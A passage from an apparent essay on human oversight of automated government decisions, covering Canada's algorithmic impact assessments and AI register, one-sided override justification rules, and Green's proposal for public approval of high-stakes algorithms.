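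Source code is more informative about a program like BOSCO, which applies written rules, than about a machine-learning model. A programmer and a lawyer can compare the code with the regulation line by line, and if they find that the code leaves out a group of eligible people, everyone in that group has grounds for a challenge.

Code alone would still do little to help a household challenging a refusal. The household would also need an expert to read the code, a copy of the data the program used, and an appeal deadline that hadn't passed during the seven years Civio's case took. It would need an appeal body that could consider new evidence, which the South African regulations did not allow. Civio's victory is more useful to journalists and auditors, who can look for errors that affect many people at once.

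### What Canada's records contain

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy rather than a statute, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a program to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the answers determine an impact level from 1 to 4. Higher levels bring more duties, and at levels 3 and 4 a person must make the final decision.

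*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a program that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas by complexity. The immigration department rated the program's impact as level 2, or moderate. The program can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone. An officer still screens approved applicants for other grounds of refusal, and officers decide all the remaining cases without seeing the program's rules or analysis.

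This design avoids several of the problems with review. The program's mistakes can directly cause a wrong approval but not a wrong refusal, and officers can't defer to a recommendation they haven't seen, though they may still guess something from the kind of files they receive. But officers can't explain why an application took the slow route, because they don't know.

The directive also seems to have affected the choice of model. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept a decision tree, a readable sequence of yes-or-no questions, because it wanted to be able to explain the results. The reviewers mainly assessed how the department had built and tested the model, not how officers used their discretion. An expert review can therefore approve a program without establishing whether the human part of the process works.

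The assessment form has 65 questions about risk, and only nine of them require a long answer. The department reported that it logs overrides, tests for bias and records changes to the program, but much of this documentation is not public. An auditor with legal powers may be able to obtain it, but an applicant who has been refused can't use it to prepare a new application.

To see what applicants understood, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5% of the posts came from groups specifically about these visas. One person quoted a letter that had refused a friend permission to change planes in Canada because the friend's finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The friend had declared C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours, and the letter did not state how much would have been enough. In such threads, other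 users suggested what to try next time, such as proof of property or a letter from an employer.

These posts are a weak basis for estimating how often reasons are inadequate, since people with a refusal or a long wait are more likely to ask for help online. An officer decided to refuse the application, so the program may not have contributed. But the letter shows that a department can use a readable model and keep extensive records and still not tell an applicant clearly why they were refused. The directive made the model easier to inspect but did not ensure that officers wrote useful reasons.

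Canada published a register of its government's AI systems in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries, from 42 federal institutions. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, so the entries could have described in detail how staff check the output. But the entries rarely described training, and nearly a quarter did not specify what data the system used. One border agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to search for possible matches for travellers, but its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the matches.

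The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications to speed up processing by officers. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. That may be a fair description, but an officer who reads a summary instead of the file could miss the same facts whether Excel or a language model produced the summary.

Das and colleagues found few completed impact assessments in the register. They also cite a count of 303 automated government tools in Canada, of which only 4%, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Outsiders can therefore check little, but the figure doesn't measure compliance, because the directive doesn't cover every tool. A translation program, for example, may not need an assessment.

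A tribunal reviewing the stopped housing benefit would need more than a complete register. It would need the version of the program in use that day, the program's input data, what the caseworker saw and the caseworker's reasons. The agency would have to have kept all of this long enough. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. Michigan's agency could recount its fraud findings years later only because it still had the old cases.

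Access to records matters as much as storing them. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can ask the national AI regulator for documents, and the regulator must obtain them from the supplier or the agency if necessary. An equality body investigating the points for the woman's neighbourhood would therefore not have to rely on the agency's cooperation, although going through the regulator adds a step.

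### When only a refusal to follow the program needs reasons

Some agencies require staff to explain a decision only when they reject a tool's recommendation. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published documents about IPIC, a British Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement action. Officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based and said that a person reviews every recommendation. The profiling program in Polish job centres had a similar rule about explanations.

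A simple calculation shows how this can influence a conscientious official. Let *q* be the chance, in the official's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *V* be the time the official would give up to get a case right instead of wrong, and *w* the time it takes to write a justification. Accepting the recommendation is worth (1 − *q*)·*V* to the official, and rejecting it is worth *q*·*V* − *w*. The official should therefore reject it only if

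*q* > 1/2 + *w*/(2*V*)

If *V* is 30 minutes and the justification takes 15, the official rejects the recommendation only if it is more than 75% likely to be wrong. Without the paperwork, the threshold would be 50%. The paperwork therefore leads an official who is 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong to accept it. This can happen even if the official isn't lazy and doesn't trust the program, and the log will show only an acceptance.

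If both choices required the same justification, *w* would cancel out and the threshold would return to 50%. But writing for 15 minutes about each of 200 recommendations a week would take 50 hours. The agency could instead require reasons for a random tenth of all recommendations, accepted or rejected. This would take five hours a week, the same time that an official who rejects 20 recommendations already spends under the one-sided rule. The software should reveal which cases are in the sample only after the official decides, so that the official has to be ready to justify any of them.

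There is a case for requiring reasons only when officials override a recommendation. Some overrides make decisions worse, as Green's review of American judges and risk scores shows, and a duty to write reasons could discourage careless or prejudiced ones. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the measures that deserve more testing. If most of the recommendations that staff override are right, fewer overrides might improve accuracy. But the rule harms people when it deters staff from overriding wrong recommendations about them. Allegheny County required a supervisor to approve dropping a "mandatory" investigation, which may have kept some mistaken investigations going, though nobody has isolated the requirement's effect.

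It would make more sense to base the duty to give reasons on how a decision affects the person. A caseworker who stops a payment should write down the evidence for stopping it, whether or not the program recommended that. Stopping a payment would then take longer than continuing it, which would let some fraud through, but the agency would at least have chosen where the extra work falls. In the Home Office example, by contrast, officials had to enter a reason in the tool for leaving someone alone but not for pursuing them.

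### Public approval before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would move the main duty from the caseworker to the leaders who choose the program. Before using a high-stakes algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that staff can oversee it, and obtain public approval. Green made this proposal after surveying 41 human oversight policies, none of which required agencies to test how people and the algorithm perform together before adopting it.

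The written justification starts with whether the agency should use an algorithm for the decision. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm. For other uses, it depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over decisions that need little judgement, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no role in decisions that need a lot of judgement. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

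Calculating a benefit rate from verified income needs little judgement, so a well-tested program could do most of it. Deciding whether a claimant deliberately hid income needs much more, because the caseworker has to consider intent and conflicting evidence. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to justify the program that flagged the woman by showing that caseworkers make better decisions with its flags than without them, even if the program predicted fraud well.

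Green suggests testing whether people can do the oversight, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. Once the program is in use, the agency would monitor overrides for racial disparities and check whether staff are losing their sense of responsibility. Green would reduce the blame on caseworkers, but not remove it entirely, if the agency had no evidence that anyone could do the oversight it asked of them.

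The agency would then publish its case, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded to them. Courts often check whether the agency did respond to the comments.

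If leaders stated how often reviewers accept an algorithm's errors, a forum such as a council could hold them to that figure. Suppose the head of a benefits agency states that caseworkers accept no more than 30% of the algorithm's wrong flags, and an audit a year later finds that they accept 60%. The council can ask the head to explain the difference, instead of asking one caseworker about one payment.

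Existing law includes some of this. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, explains that public authorities must assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. Like Canada's directive, the Act requires an assessment but not a public vote. Canada's experience suggests that officials can fill in an assessment form without giving the evidence about human oversight that Green considers essential.

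A basic test of oversight need not be expensive, although cost is one objection to these requirements, especially for a small city. An agency needs roughly 100 judgements on closed files with known wrong recommendations to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points either way, the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept. Twenty caseworkers could each receive five such files among their ordinary work. At 20 minutes a file, that is about 33 hours of staff time, plus the time to prepare the files. The agency would need more files to allow for differences between caseworkers or to compare groups of claimants. Small cities that buy the same program could share the cost, although each would still have to check that its own workloads resembled those in the test.

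Delay is a more serious objection, because a useful program does no good while it waits for approval. If the risk score that Grimon and Mills tested in Colorado had waited a year for approval, some children might have suffered injuries that it would have helped to prevent. The European Union has found that even lighter duties can be delayed when standards and supervisory bodies aren't ready. Green would apply the procedure only to high-stakes uses, and points out that an agency can make other improvements while it waits. An authority could also approve a limited trial with a comparison group, which is how researchers learned that the Colorado tool helped.

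City councillors and members of the public may also lack the expertise to judge a model. But they can ask who tested it, how often it was wrong and how many of its mistakes staff caught without understanding every weight. Public comments would let outside experts examine the answers. The agency would still write the report, though, and might present weak evidence as strong. The officials who left income averaging out of the proposal to Australia's Cabinet could have left it out of a public report too, but publication would have given welfare lawyers a chance to notice before the first letters went out. The approving body could make concealment harder by paying for its own test or giving an independent auditor access to the program.

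Majority approval is least reassuring for people whom the majority distrusts. Most voters don't claim housing benefit, and they might accept a program that wrongly stops many payments if they are told it will catch fraud. Green's list of forbidden uses would protect claimants only if it included that kind of program. Green acknowledges that making public participation work well remains an open problem. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check and went ahead with a pilot despite their opposition. Courts would therefore still need the power to overrule a council that approves such a program, and officials would still need to give claimants reasons specific enough to bring a case.
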